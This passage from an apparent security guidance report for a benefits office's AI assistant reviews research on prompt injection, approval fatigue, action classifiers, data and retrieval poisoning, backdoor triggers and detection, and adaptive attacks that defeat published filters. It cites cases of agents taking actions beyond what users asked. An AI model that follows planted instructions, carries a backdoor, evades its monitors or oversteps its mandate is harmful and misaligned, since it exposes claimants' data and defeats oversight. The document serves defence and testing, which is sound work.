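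Screen-based agents still lose much of their performance under this approach. Foerster and colleagues' system retained up to 57% of a frontier model's performance, but only when a task counted as complete if any of five attempts succeeded. With one attempt, the figure was 28%. The one-attempt figure is more relevant to an office that sends real letters, because it can't send five and keep the best. The system also used 1.88 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent. A version based on FIDES, a similar design, used 29.6 times as many because it called the planner again at every step.

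### Asking a caseworker to confirm

Some useful actions will remain risky after these changes. Requiring a person to approve them helps only if that person considers each request. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers using the company's coding agent. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

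Anthropic was promoting an automatic alternative to these prompts, and the testers had no real systems at risk, so caseworkers might do better. But other studies also found weaknesses in user review. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported cases of agents mishandling files. In 80 of these, users had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt did not make clear what the command would do. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure.

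User-written permission rules don't solve the problem if they still send users the same approval prompts. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) examined actions that went beyond what users had asked for. Under user-written rules, 148 such actions ran, and users had personally approved 133 of them.

Approval fatigue is most likely when prompts are frequent, nearly always harmless and hard to interpret. Suppose the benefits office has 40 caseworkers who must approve three tool calls for each of its 2,000 daily messages. Each caseworker would see 150 prompts a day, and by the afternoon their approvals would provide very little protection. If the office instead required approval only for emails to someone other than the claimant, and these made up 2% of messages, each caseworker would see one prompt a day and could reasonably spend a few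 minutes on it.

Removing capabilities is therefore also a way to make confirmation work. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites a report from Anthropic that its coding agent showed 84% fewer prompts when it ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it could act without asking. Users can also be asked to approve a whole plan. Users of Anthropic's agent rejected 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests that people read plans, but it doesn't prove that they notice attacks, because they may reject a plan simply because they want the work done differently.

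A good approval prompt must also show what the reviewer needs to judge the action. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the action itself may not contain this information. An email with a correctly formatted attachment, for example, looks fine until the caseworker learns that the attachment came from another household's case. The prompt should show the recipient, the case each attachment came from and whether an outsider's text influenced the draft. The software should then send exactly what the caseworker approved, with any invisible characters removed.

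A caseworker's approval can count as the procedural check that AC-3(9) allows. The security plan should state how many approvals each person handles a day, because people may keep approving prompts long after they have stopped reading them.

### Filters and training

The remaining defences are meant to stop the model from following planted instructions, or to catch the attack before it causes harm. They are fairly cheap and don't restrict what the assistant can do, so they are worth having, but they come last because they offer no guarantee. Researchers have broken many published filters by adapting their attacks.

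Training the model to rank instructions by source works best when the office's software presents claimants' letters as outside material. If the software pastes a letter into the caseworker's message, the model is less likely to tell the two apart.

Training now gives the best models much of their resistance to injection attacks. Anthropic commissioned an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to run 72 injection scenarios ten times each against several coding agents. Attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded 0.09% of the time on average without additional safeguards, and never with Anthropic's automatic safeguards. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time when it had full access and 5.83% with OpenAI's automatic review. The testers had developed the attacks against an older Anthropic model and did not adapt them to the safeguards, so a determined attacker might well do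 better.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two classifiers. The first scans outside material before the agent reads it and adds a warning if it looks like an injection. The second examines actions before they run. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the documents the agent has read or the agent's own explanations, because either could mislead it. This arrangement would protect the benefits assistant less, because the text of an outgoing email is part of the tool call and may repeat a claimant's words.

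The action classifier works in two stages. A quick first check wrongly flagged 8.5% of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, and a slower check of the flagged calls reduced false alarms to 0.4%. The complete system missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data and 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent overstepped without any attacker involved. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers, but Anthropic does not recommend it as a replacement for careful human review where the stakes are high.

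How useful such alarms are depends on how common attacks are. If a share $p$ of tool calls is hostile, and the classifier detects a share $d$ of those and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the rest, then the chance that an alarm is genuine is

$$\frac{dp}{dp + f(1-p)}.$$

Suppose 20 of the assistant's 2,000 daily tool calls are attempts to leak data. At the error rates of Anthropic's complete system, the office would get about 27 alarms, of which 19 would be genuine. With only the quick first check, it would get about 188, and nine out of ten would be false. With only one attack a day, even the complete system would produce about eight false alarms for each real one. The office would have to measure its own error rates, because letters about benefits are very different from computer code.

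Multiplying the failure rates of different defences would also be a mistake, because an attacker will look for wording that deceives more than one of them. In the earlier estimate, the office could expect one successful injection every 25 days. Adding a classifier that misses 5.7% of attacks would extend this to about 14 months only if the model and the classifier failed independently.

Output checks can be much more reliable when they test something definite, such as an email's recipient and attachments. Software can delete links and invisible characters before the email is sent. It can also search the text for other households' case numbers, though a manipulated model could evade this search by writing the numbers out as words. The model would have no such numbers to disguise if the look-up tool never returned another household's file. These output checks belong under SI-15, which the office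 would have to adopt voluntarily.

### The layers in the benefits assistant

The table lists the controls that best support each layer. The office should check which parts of AC-4 apply in the current edition of SEC530.

| Layer | Controls | Attack path it closes | What remains possible | Work the office loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One case per session | AC-6 | Opening another household's file | False statements about the open case | Comparing cases |
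| Fixed recipient and restricted network | SC-7, AC-3(9) | Sending a file to a stranger or a website | A misleading email to the claimant | Writing to employers and lawyers |
| Separate planner and labels | AC-4 | Adding tool calls; moving labelled data to the wrong person | Corrupted summaries; steering between planned branches | Jobs whose steps depend on a letter |
| Approval of unusual emails | AC-3(9) | Unusual disclosures that an attentive caseworker recognises | Attacks that look routine | A few minutes per email |
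| Input classifier and trained model | SI-10, in part | Many familiar attacks | New wording | Time spent on false alarms |
| Output checks | SI-15 | Wrong attachments, links and invisible characters | Harmful statements in ordinary prose | Replies that contain links |

No layer reliably prevents a letter from distorting the assistant's summary of it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest having a model point to the passages that support its answer. The office could show those passages, taken directly from the original document, beside each summary. A caseworker could then check the income figure against the payslip before deciding the claim, although a manipulated model might still leave out an important passage.

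## Poisoned data and altered models

Data poisoning means planting material in training data or a retrieval store to change what a model later does. For example, a caseworker who has checked a claimant's income against the payslip still needs the income limit, which the assistant takes from its policy pages. If someone has planted a false page, the assistant may quote the wrong limit even though nobody has injected an instruction. Poisoned training data can also create a backdoor in the model, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase.

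### Four points of attack

An attacker can poison the data used for pretraining, the first stage of training, or for fine-tuning. They can also plant pages in the retrieval store or replace the finished model file.

| Point of attack | Who can reach it | What the attacker gains | What the benefits office can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | Anyone whose published text a developer collects | A backdoor in every model built on that data | Only what the vendor discloses |
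| Fine-tuning data | The vendor's staff and contractors; claimants, if the office fine-tunes on their letters | A backdoor in one model and its descendants | Its own examples, but not the vendor's |
| Retrieval store | Policy staff, and outside publishers whose pages the office copies | False answers to chosen questions | Every page and every change |
| Model file | The vendor, the download site and the server's administrators | Any behaviour that training can produce, and sometimes a program that runs when the file opens | Nothing, because it rents the model |

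Tampering with pretraining data can be cheap. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance that the US National Security Agency wrote with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the UK, describes two methods. Some datasets are lists of web addresses, so an attacker can buy an expired domain and change what its addresses return. Buying enough domains to poison a dataset often costs about $1,000, and in one case $60. Wikipedia publishes copies of itself at known times, so an attacker can edit pages just before a copy is made, leaving editors little time to correct them. One analysis estimated that this could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia. These figures come from 2023 research, and the datasets with known prices hold captioned images rather than plain text, so the cost of poisoning a current language model may be quite different.

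### How many documents are enough

Earlier experiments assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, often 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, 0.1% would be roughly 155,000 documents of the length used in later tests. If attackers needed a fixed percentage, larger models would be safer because they train on more text.

Souly, Rando and colleagues tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, and gave larger models proportionally more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred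 random tokens. The documents were meant to create a backdoor that made the model write gibberish whenever it was given the trigger.

They measured success by perplexity, which is $e^L$, where $L$ is the average surprise per token, also used in membership inference. A rise of more than 50 after the trigger meant visibly garbled text. With 250 documents, models of every size passed 200, but with 100 documents the attack failed. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's, so success depended on the number of documents rather than their share of the training data.

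The figure of 250 comes from a limited test. The backdoor made the model produce gibberish, which is disruptive but doesn't steal anything. The researchers chose gibberish because they could measure it without fine-tuning the model, and they did not test whether the backdoor would survive the fine-tuning that turns a model into an assistant. Commercial models also have far more than 13 billion weights, and a real attacker's documents would have to get past the developer's filters. Even so, the result shows that an authorising official should not accept "our training set is too big to poison" as an argument.

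A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a harmful action and included the fine-tuning. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, then fine-tuned each on only clean data to make it an agent that runs commands on a computer. The backdoor made the agent download and run a program from the attacker's server. The trigger was an ordinary file path containing a particular company's name, so the attacker would not need to send the victim anything.

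With 0.1% of the pretraining data poisoned, about 500,000 documents, the largest agent ran the attacker's command on 92.7% of test prompts. The rate was 51.9% for the middle-sized agent and 13.1% for the smallest. These figures count a prompt as a success if any of 32 tries worked, which fits an attacker who can wait through repeated tries but overstates the risk from a single request. When the trigger was a rare string of characters instead, the largest agent's rate was 10.5%. A single run with 2,500 poisoned documents and the rare string succeeded on 1.4% of prompts, while a run with 50,000 succeeded on 0.8%, so neither low figure is precise.

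A reliable backdoor that steals data or runs programs therefore seems to need far more than 250 documents, at least in models this small. But the success rate rose with model size in every configuration, and nobody has published the same experiment at commercial scale.

Filtering the data is difficult because the most effective poisoned documents looked ordinary. Hu and colleagues compared sample conversations that demonstrated the backdoor with prose that stated the rule, such as a note about a routine software fix. With the file-path trigger, the prose reached 92.7%, compared with 3.2% for the conversations.

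### Why adding clean data may not help

The number of poisoned examples also matters more than their percentage in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-weight model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack. They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service.

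Adding clean data can strengthen a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a model to answer in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. Another copy of the model, fine-tuned on 5,000 of these lists, never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 normal lists for other users to the training data, the resulting model answered Michael in German 72.0% of the time and everyone else in English.

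They explain this with a simple regression. Suppose the model's tendency to answer in German is

$$a\,x_{\text{task}} + b\,x_{\text{trigger}},$$

where $x_{\text{task}}$ is 1 for a number task and $x_{\text{trigger}}$ is 1 if the prompt mentions Michael. In the poisoned examples both are always 1, so the data determine only the sum $a + b$, and training tends to put most of the weight on the task. Michael can then ask for a story and get it in English. The clean examples have the task without the trigger and without the German, which forces $a$ towards zero and leaves $b$ to account for the effect.

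NSA's guidance recommends adding clean data to "outnumber" the poisoned examples so that they no longer affect the model. These experiments show that this advice is unreliable, although Clarke and colleagues found that unrelated instruction data weakened the effect. An office that tests a supplier's dataset by training on it alone could find nothing and still create a backdoor when it combines that dataset with its own, so it needs to test the finished model.

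### Poisoned pages in the retrieval store

An attacker can plant a page in the retrieval store without training a model. *PoisonedRAG* (2024) tested this kind of attack on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model answers from retrieved text. The attacker chose a question and a false answer, then added five texts to a store of millions. The model gave the false answer 90% of the time, and the defences the researchers tried were insufficient.

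The benefits office's store holds 40,000 pages, so five planted pages would make up

$$\frac{5}{40{,}000} = 0.0125\%$$

of it. That share says very little about the danger. The search program ranks pages by how well they match the question, and the attacker writes the planted pages to match one question closely. If the program returns five pages, all five could be false, so 0.0125% of the store becomes 100% of what the model reads about the income limit.

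*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) later reduced the number further, to one text per question, and still reported better results than earlier attacks. One page is 0.0025% of the office's store. A newer model may detect that a planted page contradicts a genuine one, but only if the search returns both.

The attacker has to guess the question, which is easy in a benefits office, where caseworkers ask about the same limits every day. Getting the page into the store is harder, because only policy staff have write access. But if the office automatically copies guidance from other organisations' websites, anyone who can alter those sites can add text to the store. *RevPRAG* (2024) describes attacks that begin with a small amount of text on a website. A past decision that quotes a claimant's letter also brings an outsider's words into the store under an employee's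 name.

A planted page can carry hostile instructions, like any other text the model reads, but a false income limit is harder to defend against. The office wants the model to rely on the policy manual, so resistance to prompt injection would not help.

### Why backdoors can survive safety training

Safety training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce the average penalty $\ell$ for bad answers over a set of training prompts:

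$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{safety}}}\,[\ell(\theta, x)].$$

If none of those prompts contains the trigger, the backdoor never produces a bad answer during training, so it adds nothing to the penalty and the developer's method has nothing to correct. The training may still damage the backdoor by accident, since all training changes the weights, but developers can't rely on that.

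Experiments differ on whether further training on clean data weakens a backdoor. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, the file-path backdoor worked on 92.0% of prompts after the first round of clean fine-tuning and 92.7% after the last. It had hardly worked before fine-tuning because the model had not yet learned the format of a conversation, which the clean data taught it. *Thought-Transfer* (2026) reports that an attack on a 14-billion-weight reasoning model also survived three further passes over clean data. But Souly and colleagues found that continued clean training slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language.

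Triggers can also be things no tester would find suspicious. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Hubinger and colleagues in which a model behaved well until its system prompt gave a particular year. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) uses a city, a range of network addresses, a language and a formal writing style as triggers. An attacker targeting a single agency could choose that agency's city or network. According to *You Are the Trigger* (2026), researchers have even made fine-tuning itself a trigger. A model could then pass every test on delivery and start misbehaving when the office trains it on benefits cases.

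### How well detection works

Ordinary tests do little to detect poisoned models. The poisoned 4-billion-weight models that Hu and colleagues trained averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean one. Reading a model's answers may not help either. *SilentCall* (2026) describes backdoors in agents that make a hidden tool call while the user sees the usual reply, so the office would have to examine the tool calls themselves.

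Specialised methods do better. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that Microsoft's scanner, *Trigger in the Haystack*, found 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. This is a good result, but the test was small, and the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 21% (at 95% confidence). The scanner was less reliable on backdoors that made a model write insecure code, where the output varies. The largest model tested had 14 billion weights.

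Other methods examine a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while reading. Simple classifiers trained on activations distinguished a backdoored model that was about to misbehave from one that was not, scoring above 99% on a scale where guessing scores 50%. Some did not require the trigger to be known. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports near-perfect separation of triggered and normal prompts in models with 1 and 8 billion weights, but the researchers knew the trigger. They also found that the internal features that detect a trigger do not necessarily control the behaviour, so switching them off may not remove the backdoor.

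*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a method that finds text close to a backdoor's trigger. For a model whose trigger was a marker containing the word "deployment", the method listed several phrases about deploying software, none of which set off the backdoor. Such phrases give an investigator a useful lead but would not be convincing evidence on their own.

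In 2026 these methods are good enough that an agency running its own model should use at least one of them. The benefits office can't use them because they require access to the model's weights or activations, which only the vendor has. It can ask the vendor for scan results, including the method, the exact model version and the known error rates.

Until detection improves, agencies have to rely heavily on limiting what the assistant can do. If the look-up tool returns only the open case, a backdoored model can't fetch another. Separating the planner from the reader helps less. It confines a trigger in a claimant's email to the reader, which has no tools, but the planner still receives any trigger in the caseworker's request, such as the name of the office.

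### What the integrity controls catch

SEC 501-09 omits SI-7, so it requires no check for altered files. SEC530 restores the control, but a hash can only show whether a file differs from a copy approved earlier. The table applies both standards to five cases.

| What happened | SEC 501-09 | SEC530 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone swaps the model file on an agency's server | No required check | SI-7 finds the change at the next startup or weekly check |
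| The developer trained on poisoned data before anyone recorded a hash | Missed | Missed, because the hash matches |
| The vendor changes a rented model | Missed | Missed, unless the vendor checks and reports |
| An intruder edits an approved policy page | SC-28 requires protection but no regular check | SI-7 finds the edit if the office listed the page |
| A member of the policy staff approves a false page | Missed | Missed, because the change is authorised |

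A weekly check could also miss a page that someone plants on Monday and removes on Thursday, after caseworkers have relied on it for three days. Computing a hash takes almost no time, so the office could close this gap by having the search program compare each page's hash with the approved list before passing the page to the model.

Because VITA has set aside the supply-chain controls, the office has to put its own requirements for the model in the contract. SEC530 gives it some leverage, because VITA requires every agreement with a service provider to include liability terms that match the sensitivity of the data, and the state's chief information officer or a designee must approve them.

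### Provenance records and bills of materials

The office should begin with provenance, a record of where the model and its data came from and who changed them. NSA's guidance advises customers to seek an assurance from the developer about the data it used, and to consider requiring formal certification that the system is free of known compromised data. Because the certification covers only "known" compromises, a developer can honestly sign it without having found the poisoned data. The guidance also describes filtering web-scale data as a best-effort task with no settled method. A vendor that describes its filters and provides test results therefore gives the office more evidence than one that only signs a certificate.

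A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of a product's components. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) applies to AI software but adds no fields specific to AI. It calls for suppliers to list each component's producer, version and hash, and to issue a new SBOM with every release, but lets them leave out files that are not code. A supplier could argue that a model's weights are numbers rather than code, and deliver an SBOM that looks complete but omits the model.

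The office should therefore also request the fields in the AI-specific guidelines from the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026). The most useful ones here are:

- a hash of the weights, with the algorithm that produced it;
- the model's lineage, including any earlier model that the developer fine-tuned or distilled, which means trained a new model to imitate;
- each dataset's origin, collection method and hash;
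- the training methods, including every stage of fine-tuning;
- the security controls and test results for the model.

When someone discovers a poisoned dataset, the office can use these records to check whether its model, or any earlier model it was built from, used that data. The records do not reveal undiscovered poisoning, and the G7 group itself calls an SBOM insufficient on its own.

The G7 fields are voluntary, and a vendor may struggle to fill them in. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance* quotes Allan Friedman, who led CISA's work on SBOMs until July 2025, as calling many of the categories "hard to measure". CISA's rules for ordinary SBOMs can help here, because they require the supplier to state whether missing information is unknown or deliberately withheld. An official might accept that a vendor does not know the origin of every web page,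 but should be more worried if the vendor refuses to name the model it started from.

### Rules on model origin

State agencies may not use some models, whatever the models' records contain. VITA's *Artificial Intelligence* page lists Executive Order 46, "Banning Use of DeepSeek AI on State Government Technology". DeepSeek is a Chinese company that offers a chatbot and publishes model weights. VITA marks Executive Order 30 on the same page as rescinded, but not Executive Order 46, so an agency should treat the DeepSeek ban as in force.

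The ban is easy to apply to DeepSeek's own chatbot, but harder to apply to an American company's product that uses DeepSeek's published weights or to a model that another developer trained on DeepSeek's answers. The product's name may not reveal either connection. The lineage field in the G7 guidelines would show it, and an agency that finds one should ask VITA for a ruling before it signs. The agency can record the answer in VITA's AI vendor assessment plan and model card.

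Rules on origin address the risk that a developer might be hostile or subject to a hostile government. They give little protection against poisoned web pages. An attacker anywhere can publish text that an American developer later collects, so a permitted model still needs the other checks.

A company's online service receives the claimants' data. A state server can run published weights without sending that data out, but either model could contain a backdoor.

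### Signatures and file formats

An agency that downloads a model should verify its digital signature. The publisher computes a hash of the file and signs it with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A signature is better than a hash alone because an attacker who controls the download page can replace both the file and the hash but can't forge the signature. NSA's guidance recommends signatures for datasets too, with each revision signed by the person who made it.

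A signature proves who published the file and that nobody has changed it since. It will still be valid if the publisher trained the model on poisoned data. For a rented model, the office can ask the vendor to check the signature each time the vendor loads the weights and to report the model version with every answer.

Model files in Python's pickle format, which many older models use, can contain commands that the computer runs when it opens the file. Harmful commands of this kind are malicious code, so SI-3 applies to them. Newer formats such as safetensors store only the weights and a description of their layout. An agency should accept only formats like these, and refuse any model that needs extra code from the download site unless someone has reviewed that code. A safe format does not protect against a backdoor in the weights.

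### Write controls and review for the retrieval store

The office can protect the retrieval store better than any other part of the system because it owns every page. One member of the policy staff should propose each change and another should approve it, so that an attacker with a single stolen account can't plant a page. The reviewer should compare the text with the law or the official circular, and the software should record both names, the source and the date. The office should keep pages from outside in a separate area until someone has reviewed them.

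Reviewing all 40,000 pages again each year is probably unrealistic. The office could start with the pages that state income limits, deadlines and grounds for refusal, where one false sentence affects many claims. For the most important figures, it could avoid retrieval and have ordinary software read them from a small table that two people maintain.

Past decisions and case notes should go in a separate store, with a label that shows they may contain a claimant's words. The search program can then use only policy pages to answer policy questions.

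### Held-out tests and rollback

The office should also keep a set of test questions that neither the vendor nor the people who write the policy pages have seen. Policy experts write the correct answers from the law, not from the store. Staff run the questions whenever the model or the store changes, and investigate any answer that differs. This would catch a planted page about the income limit for a family of four if a question covers that limit, but it could miss a page about a rare exemption.

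Backdoors are harder to catch this way because the tester must supply the trigger. Tests should at least use the office's real system prompt, file paths, place names and languages, since an attacker targeting the office would probably choose a trigger that occurs there naturally. Testers should run them before and after any fine-tuning and record tool calls as well as answers.

Even a tester who knows the trigger may miss the backdoor. In the run with 2,500 poisoned documents, the backdoor appeared on 1.4% of prompts when the researchers tried each prompt 32 times. At that rate, a tester would need about 213 prompts, each run 32 times, or more than 6,800 runs in total, for a 95% chance of seeing the backdoor at least once.

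The office should keep dated copies of the system prompt and the retrieval store, with their hashes, so that it can restore them if a test fails. The contract should also require the vendor to keep the previous model version available. SI-2(6) in SEC530 requires old software versions to be removed, so the security plan must explain why an earlier model is being kept and for how long. Before switching to the earlier model, the office should check its lineage, because it may have learned from the same poisoned data.

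Restoring the document store does not correct the decisions caseworkers made while it contained the false page. If the software logs which pages it supplied for each answer, the office can find and reopen the affected cases.

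## Testing robustness before approval

Held-out questions show whether the assistant still answers correctly after a change, but not how it behaves under attack. Although version 9.1 leaves out CA-8, the benefits office can set the terms of the penetration testing that SA-11(5) requires, and ask for a particular procedure:

1. State what an attacker would want the assistant to do.
2. Fix the exact configuration and leave it alone during the test.
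3. Run known attacks.
4. Pay skilled testers to develop adaptive attacks on the whole system. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows the defence and keeps revising the attack until it works or the effort runs out.
5. Score each success by the harm it would have done.

The goals should be actions that anyone can check, such as "the assistant emails one household's file to another" rather than "the assistant is manipulated". The configuration covers the model version, system prompt, tools, permissions, filters, a dated copy of the retrieval store, and settings that look minor, such as whether step-by-step reasoning is on. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks from their competition against the model Kimi K2, 30% worked with step-by-step reasoning on and 35% with it off.

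The test should include vague requests from caseworkers, such as "deal with this letter", as well as precise ones. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates adaptive attacks, found that attacks succeeded considerably more often when the user's request was vague.

Testing starts with known attacks because they are cheap to run, and there is no point in paying an expert to attack a system that they can already break. Withstanding known attacks is very little evidence that a system is robust.

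### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

The best evidence for that comes from *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025). The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

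Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and RPO change the prompt, for example by repeating the user's request after the untrusted text. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks. Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor are separate filters. Data Sentinel and MELON run a check whose details the attacker is not supposed to know.

Each attack repeatedly proposed texts, scored how close they came to working, and kept the best candidates to revise. Either a program or people ran this loop. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported a 2% attack success rate on AgentDojo's simulated tasks, but the adaptive attack reached 96%. Data Sentinel's developers had reported that it detected almost all attacks, but Nasr and colleagues got past it in every case. They also reached success rates of 98% against RPO and 100% against Circuit Breakers.

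The table gives the results for two models on a sample of tasks from the AgentDojo benchmark. The fixed attack used a template that comes with the benchmark. The adaptive attack used an automated search that could query the system up to 800 times per task.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
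| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

An authorising official should look most closely at the GPT-5 Mini columns. A tester using only the fixed attack would have recorded a perfect score in every row, including the one with no defence. Successful searches on that model were fairly short, with medians between 38 and 110 queries.

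PIGuard held up best on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the share of ordinary tasks the model completed fell from 74% to 39%. A test of a defence should always report this share as well, since a filter could stop every attack by blocking everything.

Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 participants, who did better than the automated search. On the 29 combinations of task, model and defence that both attacked, the search succeeded in 69%, and at least one participant succeeded in every one. This comparison favours the participants because together they had many independent tries, but the best individual still succeeded in 75%.

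The search also succeeded more often when it included a description of the defence. Against MELON on the model Llama 3.3 70B, it succeeded 76% of the time without a description of how MELON works and 95% of the time with a full one. The office should therefore give its testers the design documents.

The gap between fixed and adaptive attacks is sometimes smaller. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that attack success rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones, averaged over several defences on one small model. In *AutoDojo*, 28.0% of adaptive attacks got past PIGuard on GPT-4o mini, while none of the fixed attacks did.

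None of this is evidence against designs that separate planning from reading. Nasr and colleagues left out CaMeL and similar systems because the attack was bound to fail on most of the chosen tasks. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), which describes more than 20,000 adaptive attacks on nine set-ups meant to keep secrets, supports placing defences outside the model. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. The one defence that held used ordinary code to check the model's answers before the user saw them, and it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks.

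### Newer models, stronger attackers

Models have improved a lot since 2025. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested whether adaptive attacks still work, using 100 simulated tasks. The attacker had to make the model call a particular tool unrelated to the user's request, such as one that logs a blood pressure reading when the user had asked to book a tutor. Sixteen AI agents in eight teams worked on each task and shared notes, with up to 320 tries between them.

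The most robust model, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted attack in 87% of tasks over the first 150 tries and in 66% over the full budget. Three models with downloadable weights (Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash) each resisted attack in only 1% of tasks over the full budget.

These figures probably overstate the danger to a finished product. Kurakin and colleagues switched off the Gemini models' external defences and deliberately chose mostly harmless goals. A model that will log an unrequested blood pressure reading might still refuse a harmful request, such as emailing a stranger's file.

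For a tester, the more useful finding is that the result depends heavily on the attacker. When the only change was to use Gemini 3.7 Flash as the attacker, Gemini 4 Argon resisted in all 100 tasks over the first 150 tries. A test report should therefore name the attacking model and the date, because the result is out of date as soon as attackers can get a better model.

### Official tests of agent hijacking

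The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests AI models, had reached a similar conclusion earlier. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* gives the center's new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and mentions an executive order that has federal agencies write "super intelligence", or SI, instead of AI. "SI" in a recent federal document may therefore mean super intelligence rather than refer to controls such as SI-3 or SI-10.

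CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025) reports a test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on AgentDojo. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) then wrote new attacks for that model, using some of the office tasks and holding back the rest. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time on the held-back tasks. The new attacks also worked in the travel, banking and messaging environments, although they had not been written for them.

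The model is long out of date, but two points about method still hold. The first is to repeat attacks, because the average success rate rose from 57% to 80% when CAISI tried each of five malicious tasks 25 times. The second is to report each task separately. The five ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing a user's files, deleting them and demanding a ransom, so an official can learn almost nothing about risk from their average success rate.

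CAISI and AISI have since worked on the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* recommends such competitions for testing models that already resist known attacks. It also mentions CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek's models, which were easier than leading US models to trick into sending phishing emails, running malware and giving away login details.

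AISI has also measured how long its own testers take to find a universal jailbreak, one that works across many forbidden requests. Computer Weekly reports that this time rose from minutes to several hours over successive models. That is progress, but it means that an afternoon of testing, which might once have been enough to break a model, can now find nothing.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

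If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

An attacker who sends 200 emails to a model with a 99.5% resistance rate ($p = 0.5\%$, $k = 200$) has a $1 - 0.995^{200}$, or about 63%, chance of getting at least one through. After 600 emails, the chance is about 95%.

Testers face the reverse problem. Suppose they make $n$ attempts and none succeeds. The true rate could still be above zero, and the largest value of $p$ that would produce such a clean result at least 5% of the time satisfies

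$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If 300 attempts all fail, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 1%. Even at a rate of 1%, the first formula gives an attacker a 63% chance of succeeding within 100 attempts. A single success in the 300 would raise the upper limit to about 1.6%.

### Why real attacks do not fit the formula

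Both formulas assume that attempts are independent and equally likely to work. In CAISI's repeated attacks, this assumption made the attacker look too strong. With an average success rate of 57%, 25 independent attempts should succeed practically every time, but the measured rate was 80%. Some of the five tasks were much harder than others, and repeating an attack that hardly ever works adds little.

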